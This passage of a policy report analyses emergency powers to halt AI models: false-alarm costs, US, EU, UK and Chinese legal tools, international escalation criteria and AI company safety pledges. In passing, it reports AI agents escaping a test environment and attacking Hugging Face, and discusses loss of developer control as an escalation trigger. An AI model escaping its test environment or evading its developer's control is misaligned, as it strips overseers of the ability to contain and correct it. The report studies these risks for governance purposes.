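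| Ortega's proposal | Research paper | A federal agency | 24 hours |

### Why most alarms would be false

Officials will get more false alarms if reports come faster or cover less serious events. A calculation with invented figures illustrates how much this matters.

Suppose a real emergency occurs on 1 day in 1,000, and an alarm detects 95 per cent of emergencies but also sounds on 1 per cent of the other days. Over 100,000 days, it would sound on 95 of the 100 days with emergencies and on 999 of the 99,900 without. Only 95 of those 1,094 alarms, or about 9 per cent, would be real.

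If officials halt the system at every alarm, they pay for every halt but avoid harm only 9 per cent of the time. A halt is therefore worthwhile only if it costs less than about 9 per cent of the harm it would avoid in a real emergency. If it would avoid $1 billion of harm, it is worthwhile up to a cost of about $87 million.

Suppose that a full shutdown would cost $150 million, mostly because of disruption to hospitals and other users. Ordering one based on the alarm alone would lose $63 million on average. A mild first step, such as limiting new accounts and disabling the model's ability to run commands, might cost $5 million and prevent 40 per cent of the harm. This would save about $35 million on average, so it is worth doing immediately.

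The mild step also gives people time to check the alarm. Suppose a second, independent test confirms 90 per cent of real emergencies and wrongly confirms 10 per cent of false alarms. Once it confirms an alarm, the chance that the emergency is real rises from 9 to about 46 per cent. If $600 million of harm can still be prevented, a shutdown at that point saves about $277 million on average, which is more than its $150 million cost. The second test must be independent because one that relies on the same faulty logs will repeat the first test's mistake.

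Reducing false alarms raises the share of alarms that are real far more than catching the last few emergencies does. If the alarm caught every emergency, that share would still be only about 9 per cent. Cutting false alarms from 1 ordinary day in 100 to 1 in 1,000 would raise it to 49 per cent. Nobody knows the true rates for AI incidents, and they will change as models do. If serious emergencies happen on 1 day in 10,000 and false alarms on 1 ordinary day in 100, fewer than 1 alarm in 100 will be real.

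The calculation sometimes favours a halt. If the possible harm were $100 billion, a 9 per cent chance of it would justify a halt costing up to $8.7 billion. Waiting for a second test is a mistake if most of the harm would happen in the meantime.

Neither proposal allows drastic action on an alarm alone, since a 9 per cent chance is neither compelling evidence nor proof that an incident has occurred. But each applies the same standard to orders for mild measures as to orders for severe ones. The federal bill's optional framework comes closest to solving this problem. It would have companies prepare graduated measures for use on evidence of a "credible risk". Legislators could extend that standard to brief, mild orders and keep the higher one for a shutdown.

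### Abuse of emergency powers

A government could use a shutdown power against a company it dislikes, or keep an order in force after the danger has passed. The Cato Institute, a libertarian research group, is most worried about existing state emergency laws. Legislators wrote many of them for floods, fires and enemy attacks, but defined a disaster broadly enough to include almost any man-made threat to life or property. A governor who declares an AI emergency under such a law might be able to suspend regulations, restrict movement and commandeer private property.

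The pandemic is Cato's main example. Michigan's governor extended emergency declarations under a 1945 law until the state's supreme court struck the law down. In 2021, Pennsylvania's voters limited declarations to 21 days unless the legislature extends them. These limits came after governors had used the powers and opinion on them had divided along party lines.

Cato proposes to set limits in advance:

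- **Trigger:** objective findings, possibly from a technical body independent of the company involved, and perhaps only for named kinds of incident, such as an AI system disrupting the power grid.
- **Approval:** a declaration lapses unless the legislature ratifies it within a short period, such as 14 days.
- **Duration:** the declaration expires after a fixed time, and each renewal needs a new vote and new evidence.
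- **Scope:** the law lists which tools officials may use in an AI incident and excludes the most sweeping, such as commandeering property or suspending unrelated laws.

Governors could still act in the first hours, so a fixed expiry date would do little to slow the initial response. It is harder to defend if the system is still dangerous on the fourteenth day and the legislature cannot agree to renew the halt. But after two weeks of gathering evidence, officials should be able to persuade legislators of a real danger, and the law could allow one short extension if they need more time.

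The two proposals meet some of these conditions. Each creates a specific power over AI systems, which is safer than applying a law written for floods. California's plan adds early court review and a duty to lift the order. Under the federal bill, the Secretary who determines that an incident has occurred also hears the company's first appeal. The bill's most serious omission is a time limit, which a 14-day limit with a vote to renew would fix. The June controls lasted 18 days, so under such a limit Commerce would have had to explain them to Congress.

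### Economic disruption

Gary Barlet of the security firm Illumio told ITPro that a shutdown could stop businesses' work overnight and that officials might cause economic harm by using the power too aggressively or without clear standards. Darren Guccione of Keeper Security thinks smaller companies are most exposed because they are more likely to depend on the same few models. Rand Paul asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions.

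Paul was objecting to Kennedy's bill, but the question also applies to Lieu's. Few medical software companies earn $500 million a year from a system built on a frontier model, so most would have no duties under Lieu's bill. They would still lose service if their supplier received an order. Supporters reply that people are more willing to use AI if it can be stopped reliably. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, for example, expects developers that can shut down their systems to win customers from those that can't. That is plausible for a hospital choosing a supplier, but it doesn't help the hospital during a shutdown.

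A dangerous model may have to go offline whether or not a statute exists, but a statute can require milder measures first, warnings to users, and fallbacks for essential services. Neither proposal clearly requires fallbacks, although the federal department could include them in its rules. Customers are not well prepared to manage alone. In a survey of 459 security and compliance professionals by the software company Kiteworks, cited by ITPro, 79 per cent of organisations had no tested way to shut down an active AI agent in real time.

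### Copies beyond reach

The most basic objection, from Charlotte Wilson of the security firm Check Point, is that AI already runs on phones, laptops and networks everywhere, and someone would have to find all of it before shutting it down. Open-weight models are the clearest example of this problem. In an interview that the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu (2026) published in August, though, Lieu based the urgency of his bill on what "closed-weight models" were doing.

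The bill could cover a large company that hosts an open-weight model for paying customers, but not one that only publishes the parameters for others to download. When the department updates the definitions, it must consider how companies release parameters, so it could try to widen the coverage. Wider coverage would not bring back copies people have already downloaded. A developer can prevent this problem only before release, by keeping the parameters private until it has tested what the model can do.

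The objection is weaker for the systems behind this year's incidents, since Anthropic and OpenAI were both able to stop their own models. A power limited to hosted models would therefore have been useful in 2026. Its value will fall if open-weight models catch up, or if someone steals a leading model's parameters. American orders may also have little effect on a company whose staff and servers are all abroad. Another government would have to issue any order there.

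## Emergency arrangements in the EU, the UK and China, and between states

The European Commission, the EU's executive, already has a power that the two American proposals would create. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand that a company take an AI model off the EU market. British ministers would have to rely on more general laws. China has included AI in its national emergency planning but leaves most of the detail to non-binding guidance. Governments have agreed very little about what to do when an incident crosses a border.

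### The Commission's powers

The EU's AI Act of 2024 covers general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, and sets extra requirements for the most capable ones. The Commission enforces these rules through its AI Office. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that fines can reach 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

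Articles 91 to 93 set out what the Commission can do. The speeds in the table are estimates.

| Step | What the Act requires | How fast |
|---|---|---|
| Request information (Article 91) | The request must give its legal basis, its purpose and a deadline | Hours to send, days or weeks to answer |
| Evaluate the model (Article 92) | The AI Office consults a board of member states, and must either lack information or be investigating a systemic risk | Weeks |
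| Request mitigation, such as a new filter (Article 93) | An evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" | Only after the evaluation |
| Request that the company restrict, withdraw or recall the model (Article 93) | The measure is "necessary and appropriate" | Possibly hours, more likely days |

When the AI Office evaluates a model, it can appoint independent experts and demand access to the model, including its source code, according to the European Commission's *Article 92* page. A draft of the detailed rules, described in Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules*, also listed the model's parameters and the machines that host it. Such an evaluation is useful for finding out what went wrong, but much too slow for responding to a sudden incident.

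According to the European Commission's *Article 93* page, the Commission needs an evaluation before it can request mitigation, but the clause on restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model doesn't mention one. Read literally, this means the Commission could use the severe measures sooner than the mild ones. It could partly get around this by requesting a narrow restriction, such as limiting a model to verified customers. A court might also decide that withdrawing a model without any evaluation was not "necessary and appropriate".

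Companies usually have a right to be heard before an authority acts. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* page explains that they have the procedural rights in Article 18 of a 2019 EU regulation on product checks. That article normally gives a company at least ten working days to respond. If the matter is too urgent for that, the authority can act first, but it must then hear the company as soon as possible and promptly review the measure.

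So the Commission could probably make a lawful request within hours, but the Act sets no standard of evidence for an urgent case and no deadline for complying. As an alternative, a company can propose its own safeguards during talks with the AI Office, and the Commission can make them binding and close the matter.

The measure is also formally a request, so a company that refused would keep its model running while the Commission prepared a fine. Suppose a company has a turnover of $20 billion and earns a quarter of it by selling one model in the EU. Withdrawing the model there would cost about $14 million a day, while the maximum fine would be $600 million, or about 44 days of those sales. If the company expects to be fined, obeying is much cheaper in a short emergency.

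### Reporting deadlines, and what the Commission has done so far

The Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents without undue delay. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply, sets fixed deadlines for these reports, counted from when the company learns that its model was involved.

| Incident | First report due within |
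|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's parameters | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights | 15 days |

In the payment network case, a developer that learned of the intrusion on Friday evening would have until Wednesday to report a breach. If the intruders had permanently wrecked the network, the report would be due on Sunday. Both deadlines are far too late for the AI Office to help contain the attack, although the office could still warn other companies. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, which compares the Code with Chinese rules, notes that a report does not count as an admission of wrongdoing, which should make companies less reluctant to report early.

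The Commission has publicly used only the mildest of its powers, the request for information. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August, which is probably when the Commission announced them.

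Some requests concerned the safety and security of models, and others concerned copyright and training data. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) counts more than thirty recipients in all. Mondaq gives that figure for the copyright requests alone, so far fewer companies may have had to answer questions about safety.

When a journalist asked about OpenAI's agents on 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier replied that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). A recall would not have helped much against July's attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI had not released the main model involved.

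By October the Commission was reviewing the companies' replies, including some from Chinese firms, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). The requests do not imply that any company broke the rules. The Commission does not appear to have restricted or recalled any model since.

### Britain's general emergency powers

Britain has no equivalent of the AI Act. The government rejected an amendment that would have added a shutdown power to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which it introduced in November 2025. In an emergency, ministers would therefore depend on powers not specific to AI.

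The bill itself contains one. As introduced, it brings large data centres under cybersecurity regulation and lets the Technology Secretary direct regulated organisations to take particular steps when a threat to their systems endangers national security. In the payment network case, the minister might be able to order a data centre to isolate the machines the intruders were using. The power would probably not cover a fault that made a model give hospitals wrong doses, since there would have been no attack.

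The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 is broader. It lets ministers make emergency regulations when an event threatens serious damage to human welfare, which can include disruption to the supply of money or to health services. The payment case could involve both. The regulations can do almost anything an Act of Parliament can, which should include ordering a company to stop providing a model in Britain.

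Ministers must be satisfied that the need is urgent and that existing law may not be enough. The regulations lapse after seven days unless Parliament approves them, and after 30 days in any case, though ministers can make new ones. These limits are close to those the Cato Institute wants for American governors. No government has used this part of the Act, so officials would be trying it for the first time during an attack. They could save some hours by drafting the regulations for an AI incident now.

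A dedicated power would improve on this by letting Parliament name the official who decides, require companies to maintain the controls, and start with milder measures than emergency regulations. American companies run many of the models that British organisations use, often from data centres abroad. An order under the new power, like one under the existing laws, could therefore stop a company from serving customers in Britain but might not stop the model itself. British users can also lose access to a model because of another government's order, as they did with Fable 5 in June.

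### China's laws, guidance and proposals

In February 2025 the Chinese government's new National Emergency Response Plan listed AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. In April President Xi Jinping told the Politburo, the Communist Party's leadership, that China needed systems for early warning and emergency response in AI. The table, based mainly on *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, separates binding requirements for companies from voluntary guidance.

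| Document | Status | What it contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency Response Law | Law | Four phases for any emergency: prevention, early warning, response and recovery |
| Interim measures on generative AI (2023) | Binding regulation | Security assessment and registration of public services that could influence opinion |
| National Emergency Response Plan (2025) | Government plan | Lists AI among the risks that officials should monitor and prevent |
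| AI Safety Governance Framework (updated 2025) | Non-binding guidance | Names loss of control and help with weapons as risks, and grades risks by use, scale and the system's level of intelligence |
| Emergency guidelines for generative AI (2025) | Official guidance | Ten types of incident, four levels of severity, and steps for each phase |
| Frontier safety policies | Researchers' proposal | Safeguards that become stricter as a model becomes more dangerous |

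A national standards committee, TC260, wrote the emergency guidelines and co-wrote the framework with China's computer emergency team, CNCERT. Neither document gives an official the power to shut down a model. The binding rules mostly concern the information a service provides to the public, so they may not apply to a model that a company is still testing internally.

The researchers want regulators to require every leading developer to have a frontier safety policy, a published plan that links dangerous abilities to safeguards. The developer would test its models regularly. It might filter requests more strictly or restrict access for a moderately risky model, and it would hold back a model too dangerous for public use. If an emergency happened anyway, the company would suspend access for its own staff as well as the public. Afterwards it would investigate without assigning blame, so that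 staff would speak freely, and practise its response in regular exercises.

The proposal's levels depend on what a model can do, while the severity levels in the official guidelines depend on how bad an incident is. A developer needs both kinds of levels. But the researchers say they are more interested in preventing emergencies than in responding to them, and their paper gives much less detail on the first hours of an emergency than on prevention.

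The response to OpenClaw in early 2026 gives some idea of how Chinese authorities act in practice. This open-source AI agent had spread quickly through technology companies and local governments. CNCERT warned that it could misunderstand an instruction and delete emails or important production data. Because no developer could have switched off every copy, central regulators then restricted its use in state-owned companies and government agencies. Restricting use is probably easier in China, where the state controls so many large organisations, but even there the restriction did not cover private users.

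### When an incident needs an international response

*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) proposes eight criteria for a government to use when deciding whether to involve other countries in its response to a serious AI incident. There are three possible outcomes: "escalate" if countries need to coordinate, "alert" if they should share information or offer support, and "discard" if no international response is needed.

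Three kinds of incident go straight to "escalate", even if nobody has yet suffered harm: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, theft of a model's parameters, and loss of control by the developer. Gomez and colleagues take this idea from the World Health Organization's rules, which require notification of even a single case of smallpox. Other incidents escalate only if their harm reaches level 4 ("severe") or 5 ("catastrophic") and containing them requires more than one country.

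The table applies the criteria to the July attack on Hugging Face. The answers are an interpretation of the published facts and do not come from the paper.

| Criterion | Answer for the July attack |
|---|---|
| 1. Did AI help cause the incident? | Yes |
| 2. Does an exclusion apply, such as for military use? | No |
| 3. Does it belong to a type that escalates immediately? | Perhaps, if escaping from a test counts as loss of control |
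| 4. Does it share a cause with recent incidents? | Yes, with the agents' activity in May and June |
| 5. Has it caused recognised harm, at level 4 or above? | Some harm, but apparently below level 4 |
| 6. Does containing it require several countries? | No, the two companies contained it |
| 7. Has it done permanent damage that affects other countries? | Apparently not |
| 8. Was it a near miss that revealed a wider weakness? | Yes |

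The result depends almost entirely on criterion 3. The agents' escape sounds like a loss of control, but OpenAI could still stop them once it knew what they were doing. If that means the company had kept control, the incident reaches only "alert", through criterion 8. Officials using this scheme would need a much more exact definition of loss of control before an emergency, or each country would pick the reading that suited it.

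Gomez and colleagues tried the criteria on ten cases. Five led to "escalate", two to "alert" and three to "discard". The scheme worked well for sudden, serious events with a clear cause, such as a state-sponsored hacking campaign that used AI. It had more trouble with harm that builds up gradually. The chatbot Grok, for example, produced about 6,700 non-consensual sexualised images an hour at its peak. Each image on its own might rate only level 2 or 3, so the scheme groups incidents with a common cause and judges them together.

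Even then, according to the paper, neither this case nor one about psychological harm reached level 4 in any single category of harm, yet both ended in "escalate". That suggests the outcomes depended on judgement more than the flowchart implies. The people who designed the criteria also applied them, so a better test would be to give the same cases to officials from several countries and compare their answers.

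Countries would also need somewhere to send an escalated case. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report by the World Internet Conference, a Chinese-led international body, assessed 24 countries' preparations from public documents. Fewer than 30 per cent had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. Emergency response and cross-border notification were also among the weakest areas. Some governments may have secret plans, but these are of little use to foreign officials who need to know whom to call.

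### Drafting agreements before a crisis

*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a Chatham House paper by Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026), describes a binding global agreement on AI as close to impossible for now. The United States sees no reason to restrain its own industry by treaty, and China cannot accept inspections that would give outsiders access to its companies' models. The paper argues that a crisis could break the deadlock, as the Chernobyl disaster did for rules on nuclear safety. Governments would then have little time to negotiate, so they should have a text ready.

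Their main example comes from environmental policy. The United States had drafted an amendment to phase down hydrofluorocarbons, gases used in refrigeration, years before other countries were willing to accept one. When opinion shifted, the existing draft helped countries agree on the Kigali Amendment of 2016 relatively quickly.

For AI, Chatham House recommends that countries settle the scope of an agreement, its main obligations and its technical language in advance. The text should be in separate parts, so that governments can use those that fit the crisis, and should rely on existing bodies for enforcement. It should also set "red lines", such as AI help in designing biological weapons, that would trigger certain procedures once crossed.

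The Kigali example supports only part of this. Hydrofluorocarbons do their damage over decades, so saving a few years of negotiation mattered a great deal. But even a well-drafted treaty will not stop an attack that is over in a weekend. Chatham House is mostly concerned with the rules countries adopt after a crisis, and it accepts that countries may not use a draft if they lack the political will.

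Some of its other proposals are better suited to the first hours. International organisations could write their own emergency procedures without waiting for a treaty. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators, could extend its crisis arrangements to shocks caused by AI. Governments' AI safety institutes could form joint teams of technical experts, starting with allies that already share intelligence. Such a team could have compared Amazon's evidence with Anthropic's in June if the United States had wanted a second opinion.

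Chatham House also wants governments to have contingency powers that become available automatically when stated conditions are met. Officials could then demand data from companies and impose temporary restrictions, subject to courts and transparency rules. This is less risky than an automatic shutdown because people still decide whether to use the powers.

### The US–China incident channel

Chatham House recommends private lines between governments, like the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up after the Cuban missile crisis. The United States and China announced a similar line when Xi visited Washington in September 2026. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements. The United States promises a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", where SI stands for superintelligence, President Trump's preferred term for AI.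 China uses the term "AI incidents". The two terms probably mean the same thing, but someone will have to define which incidents the channel covers.

In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the United States and China were setting up a direct channel to warn each other promptly about serious incidents, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. He also expected them to exchange methods for testing models before release. His wording suggests that the channel was not yet working.

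Xi and Trump met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control. Bessent later said the two leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. However, VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this.

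Neither government appears to have published who will answer the line, how quickly they must reply, or what a warning should contain. Tense relations could also discourage warnings. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips, and China objected. Officials who suspect each other of seeking an advantage may hesitate to admit that one of their country's models is out of control, especially if admitting it would reveal what the model can do.

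A warning also requires somebody to know about the incident, and OpenAI did not learn of its agents' attack until 20 July. The channel might be more useful for asking privately, before anyone names a culprit, whether the other country's developers recognise an attack. The two governments could agree now that such a question is not an accusation.

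## Company safety pledges and the proposed registry of response plans

The line between Washington and Beijing will work only if each government expects the other to use it even when that is embarrassing. Company safety pledges have a similar problem. A developer can easily promise to stop a dangerous model, but if it does stop, it will lose money and customers while its rivals carry on. Economists have studied why such promises fail and what can make people keep them.

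### Binding oneself in advance

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling explained how people can gain by giving up a choice. In one of his examples, a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer, and the seller would accept anything above $15,000. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Paying $17,000 would then leave him $2,000 worse off than walking away. A seller who can see the bet and knows the buyer cannot cancel it will accept $16,000. If the buyer had only said that $16,000 was his final offer, the seller could have waited for him to change his mind.

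Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott applied similar reasoning to governments in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977). They showed that the best policy to announce may not be the best one to carry out later, even if the government's aims haven't changed and nothing unexpected has happened. Suppose a government wants to keep people from building on a flood plain. If everyone believed it would never build flood defences there, nobody would build houses. But people know that once enough houses are standing, the government will protect them, so they build.

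### An empty threat and a bond

Suppose a cloud company warns a developer that it will shut down the developer's model if the model causes serious harm. When an incident happens, a shutdown would prevent harm of 40 but cost the cloud company 60 in lost revenue and legal claims. Even if the company counts all the harm as its own loss, it does better by doing nothing. The developer can predict this, so the threat isn't credible.

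Now suppose that the cloud company has deposited a bond of 30 with a third party, and forfeits it if it fails to act.

| | Without the bond | With the bond |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of doing nothing | 40 | 40 + 30 = 70 |
| Cost of shutting down | 60 | 60 |
| Cheaper choice | Do nothing | Shut down |

Any bond above 20 would be enough. If only 10 of the harm fell on the cloud company and the rest on its neighbours, the bond would have to be above 50.

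A bond that makes a cloud company spend 60 to avoid harm of 40 can still be worthwhile, because a developer that believes the threat will take more care to prevent an incident. Suppose the chance of an incident is 50 per cent if the threat is empty and 10 per cent if it is credible. The expected loss is then 20 without the bond (half of 40) and 6 with it (a tenth of 60). Once an incident has begun, however, the cloud company will want to cancel the bond, so someone else has to hold the money and decide whether the company has forfeited it.

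The same reasoning explains why nobody would believe a promise never to rescue anyone, as Judge argued about banks. Suppose a government announces that it will not help hospitals that lose the single AI model they rely on. If emergency help would cost 20 and prevent harm of 50, the government will help anyway. The hospitals know this, so some won't pay for a fallback. A bond that the government forfeits if it helps would make the refusal credible only if the bond exceeded 30, and the government would then be penalizing itself for protecting patients. Central banks can avoid making such a promise by keeping their rescue terms vague, but for hospitals it seems better to require the fallback in advance.

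### Anthropic's pledge to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic became the first AI company to publish a safety framework of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy defined AI Safety Levels (ASLs), sets of safeguards that become stricter as models become more dangerous. Anthropic (2023) promised that if its models became too capable for its safeguards, it would pause until the safeguards were adequate. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

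The table compares that policy with Anthropic's May 2025 version, the last before the change, and with Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February.

| Version | Wording | What it allowed if rivals were less careful |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | "we commit to pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" | Looser limits only in an extreme emergency, such as reckless development by a rogue state |
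| May 2025 | "we will pause training until we have implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard" | Lower safeguards if a rival crossed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent ones |
| February 2026 | "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally", about the safeguards it recommends for the whole industry | No promise to delay in a close race with a careless rival |

Anthropic had also written in 2023 that other companies' dangerous models would not make it acceptable for its own to be dangerous. The 2025 exception already weakened that principle.

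Under the new policy, Anthropic keeps its existing safeguards but promises to delay development in only two situations, both involving models powerful enough to compress two years of AI progress into one. If Anthropic has a clear lead, it will delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until the lead is gone. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such models has contained the risk, it will delay until it matches them. A close race in which at least one competitor is careless seems more likely than either situation. In April Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks this appropriate, which doesn't commit it to pausing.

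The pledge mostly covered training and releasing models, so it was a way of preventing emergencies. But the 2025 version also covered models already in use. If Anthropic could not put the required safeguards in place at once, it might block some responses or switch users to a weaker model for particular subjects, and it would withdraw the model if those measures were not enough. The company also promised to run exercises for incidents such as a severe jailbreak. The governance commitments in the 2026 policy don't include those exercises, though Anthropic may still run them.

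### Reasons for the change, and criticism of it

Anthropic (2026) explained its decision in a post on the day the new policy took effect. Its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. For example, its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive. The federal government had also shifted its focus to competitiveness and growth, and one company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements alone. RAND describes security against the most capable states' top-priority hacking operations as "currently not possible".

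The new policy's main argument is that if a careful developer pauses while others continue, the least careful developers set the pace of development, and the careful one may lose its ability to do safety research.

Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment for the research centre GovAI, also write that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so would have triggered expensive safeguards or a pause. Any trigger has this weakness if the company that pays for the response also decides whether the trigger has occurred.

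The harshest criticism comes from the blogger thezvi, whose post *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* argues that Anthropic broke promises other people had relied on, which will make it harder for AI companies and governments to trust one another. The post quotes Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, as saying that Anthropic employees told him on more than a dozen occasions that the policy bound them "to a mast". When someone complained that the policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause, Evan Hubinger, a senior employee at the company, replied that the conditions were "very clear". Habryka thinks such assurances benefited Anthropic greatly by making work there more acceptable to people worried about AI.

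Both critics argue that a company should face consequences for breaking a promise, even when breaking it is right, because otherwise nobody has a reason to believe the next one. Neither wanted Anthropic to keep the pledge simply because it had made it. Habryka calls the old policy unworkable, and thezvi thinks it better to abandon a promise openly than to break it quietly later.

Williams and Freund worry that Anthropic is now more likely to release a model whose risks are unacceptable, because doing so under the old pledge would have attracted public scrutiny. Eleven other companies have adopted similar frameworks and may weaken theirs too. But Williams and Freund had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and on balance they prefer the new policy's honesty. They welcome its regular risk reports, which explain why the company went ahead with a model, though Anthropic still largely evaluates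 its own work.

Anthropic's pledge lacked most of what made Schelling's bet work. Anthropic itself judged whether its models had crossed a threshold, and its board could rewrite the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body. The company stood to lose only its reputation by breaking the pledge. Its managers presumably decided that losing some of that reputation in February would hurt the company less than having to pause alone later. The argument about competition is still serious, because a bigger penalty might have made Anthropic pause but would not have stopped anyone else.

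### The White House accord

A joint pledge could partly solve that problem. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026).

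Several competitors signed the accord together, so no company has to accept the burden alone. The accord also improves on Anthropic's pledge by adding an outside auditor, who could notice when a company falls short. But it is voluntary and legally unenforceable, according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026), although Trump called it "morally binding".

The reported terms also concern how companies supervise themselves, and include no promise to stop a model at a stated point. In the payment network case, the accord might mean that a board committee had discussed intrusions beforehand, but the developer would find nothing in it about what to do on Friday evening. Amazon and Microsoft, which run two of the largest cloud services, are not among the reported signatories.

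### A registry of response plans

Anthropic's conditional promises depend on what its competitors do, and Anthropic admits that it will often lack enough information to know. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a 2026 University of Amsterdam paper by Mengesha, proposes a way to supply some of that information. Mengesha argues that companies underinvest in preparing for emergencies because they bear the cost while everyone shares the benefit. They also avoid stating exactly what they would do, because vagueness helps them negotiate with regulators and competitors. As a result, they have to hold their most important conversations for the first time during a crisis.

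His proposed Scenario Response Registry would work as follows:

1. An independent technical panel with rotating members writes a library of scenarios. One might be a cyberattack that disables safety procedures in biological laboratories.
2. Developers, cloud companies, operators of critical infrastructure and government agencies file dated plans in a standard form. Each plan gives the trigger, the action and the resources set aside for it.
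3. A public authority compares the plans, looks for gaps and overlaps, and suggests improvements.
4. Participants practise in regular tabletop exercises, where they talk through an imaginary emergency. The panel updates the scenarios after exercises and real incidents.
5. Good plans could earn a company lighter regulation, access to public computing power or the right to bid for government contracts. A company could forfeit a bond if its own trigger occurs and it fails to act. Its score could also affect how closely auditors examine it and how much capital it must hold.

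The payment network case shows what the comparison in the third step might find. Suppose the participants filed these invented plans.

| Who files | If | Then | With |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | An agency confirms that intruders are using the model | Withdraw the model within an hour | Four engineers on call |
| Agency | The developer reports an intrusion | Confirm or reject the report within two hours | Two analysts |
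| Cloud company | The developer withdraws the model | Start the fallback model within 15 minutes | Capacity for 6,000 requests an hour |
| Hospital group | The model stops working | Send all requests to the fallback model | Software tested at 10,000 requests an hour |

The plans fail together, although each looks sensible by itself. The developer and the agency are waiting for each other, and the payment network that discovered the intruders isn't in the table. If somebody withdraws the model, the hospitals will send 4,000 more requests an hour than the fallback model can handle. An official could find these faults on paper in perhaps an afternoon.

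Mengesha considers a global registry unrealistic because governments and companies don't trust one another enough. One country or a pair of allies could run a first version, which would need only some scenarios, willing participants, a reviewing body and regular exercises. He suggests that being open about plans might greatly improve coordination even without legal commitments.

### Experiments on uncertain thresholds

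To support his argument, Mengesha cites experiments on climate tipping points that Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg published in 2014. Members of a group each decided how much of their own money to put into a common fund. If the total fell short of a threshold, a simulated catastrophe cost every member a large sum. Barrett and Dannenberg varied how precisely the players knew the threshold. Groups often avoided the catastrophe when the threshold lay within a narrow range but almost always failed when the range was wide, and their behaviour changed sharply at a certain width.

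A calculation with invented figures shows why. Suppose ten players would each lose $15 in a catastrophe, and the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere in a range $100 wide. Once total contributions are within that range, each extra dollar reduces the chance of catastrophe by 1 percentage point. This is worth $1.50 to the group but only 15 cents to the player who pays, so a selfish player keeps the dollar. If the range is only $10 wide, the same dollar reduces the chance by 10 percentage points, which is worth $1.50 to the player who pays. Paying becomes worthwhile for a selfish player once the range is narrower than $15.

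Mengesha claims more than the experiments support. He writes that cooperation collapses when either the location of the threshold or the consequences of crossing it are uncertain. But in an earlier experiment, published in 2012, Barrett and Dannenberg found that uncertainty about the consequences made little difference. He also attributes the collapse to players' uncertainty about one another's responses, whereas the experimenters varied players' knowledge of the catastrophe.

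In the 2012 experiment, players could also make non-binding announcements of how much they intended to pay. Cooperation still collapsed when the threshold was uncertain. A registry without penalties could fail in the same way, because the plans companies file would also be non-binding.

The results probably apply best to the situation Anthropic described, in which several developers pay to reduce a shared risk and none knows how much safety is enough. They apply less well to the first hours of an incident. Players in the laboratory had equal power, while in the payment case the developer may be able to stop the intruders by itself. The players also had only small sums at stake. Companies deal with each other repeatedly, so one that breaks its word may suffer for it later.

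If the point at which AI becomes catastrophic remains unknown, a registry could tie obligations to observable events instead. For example, an agent leaving its test environment is a usable trigger even if nobody knows how close that is to disaster.

### How the registry could fail

Mengesha expects some organisations to file detailed plans that they have no ability or intention to carry out. The registry should therefore score what participants do in exercises, some of them unannounced, as well as what they write. For example, it could require a hospital group that claims to have a fallback to switch to it for an hour on a normal working day, since tabletop exercises alone would not show whether the fallback model is too slow.

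Bonds create a different temptation, because a company that loses money only when its own trigger occurs will be tempted to write one that almost never occurs, or one so vague that nobody can prove it has. The authority would have to set minimum triggers and appoint someone independent to judge whether a trigger has occurred.

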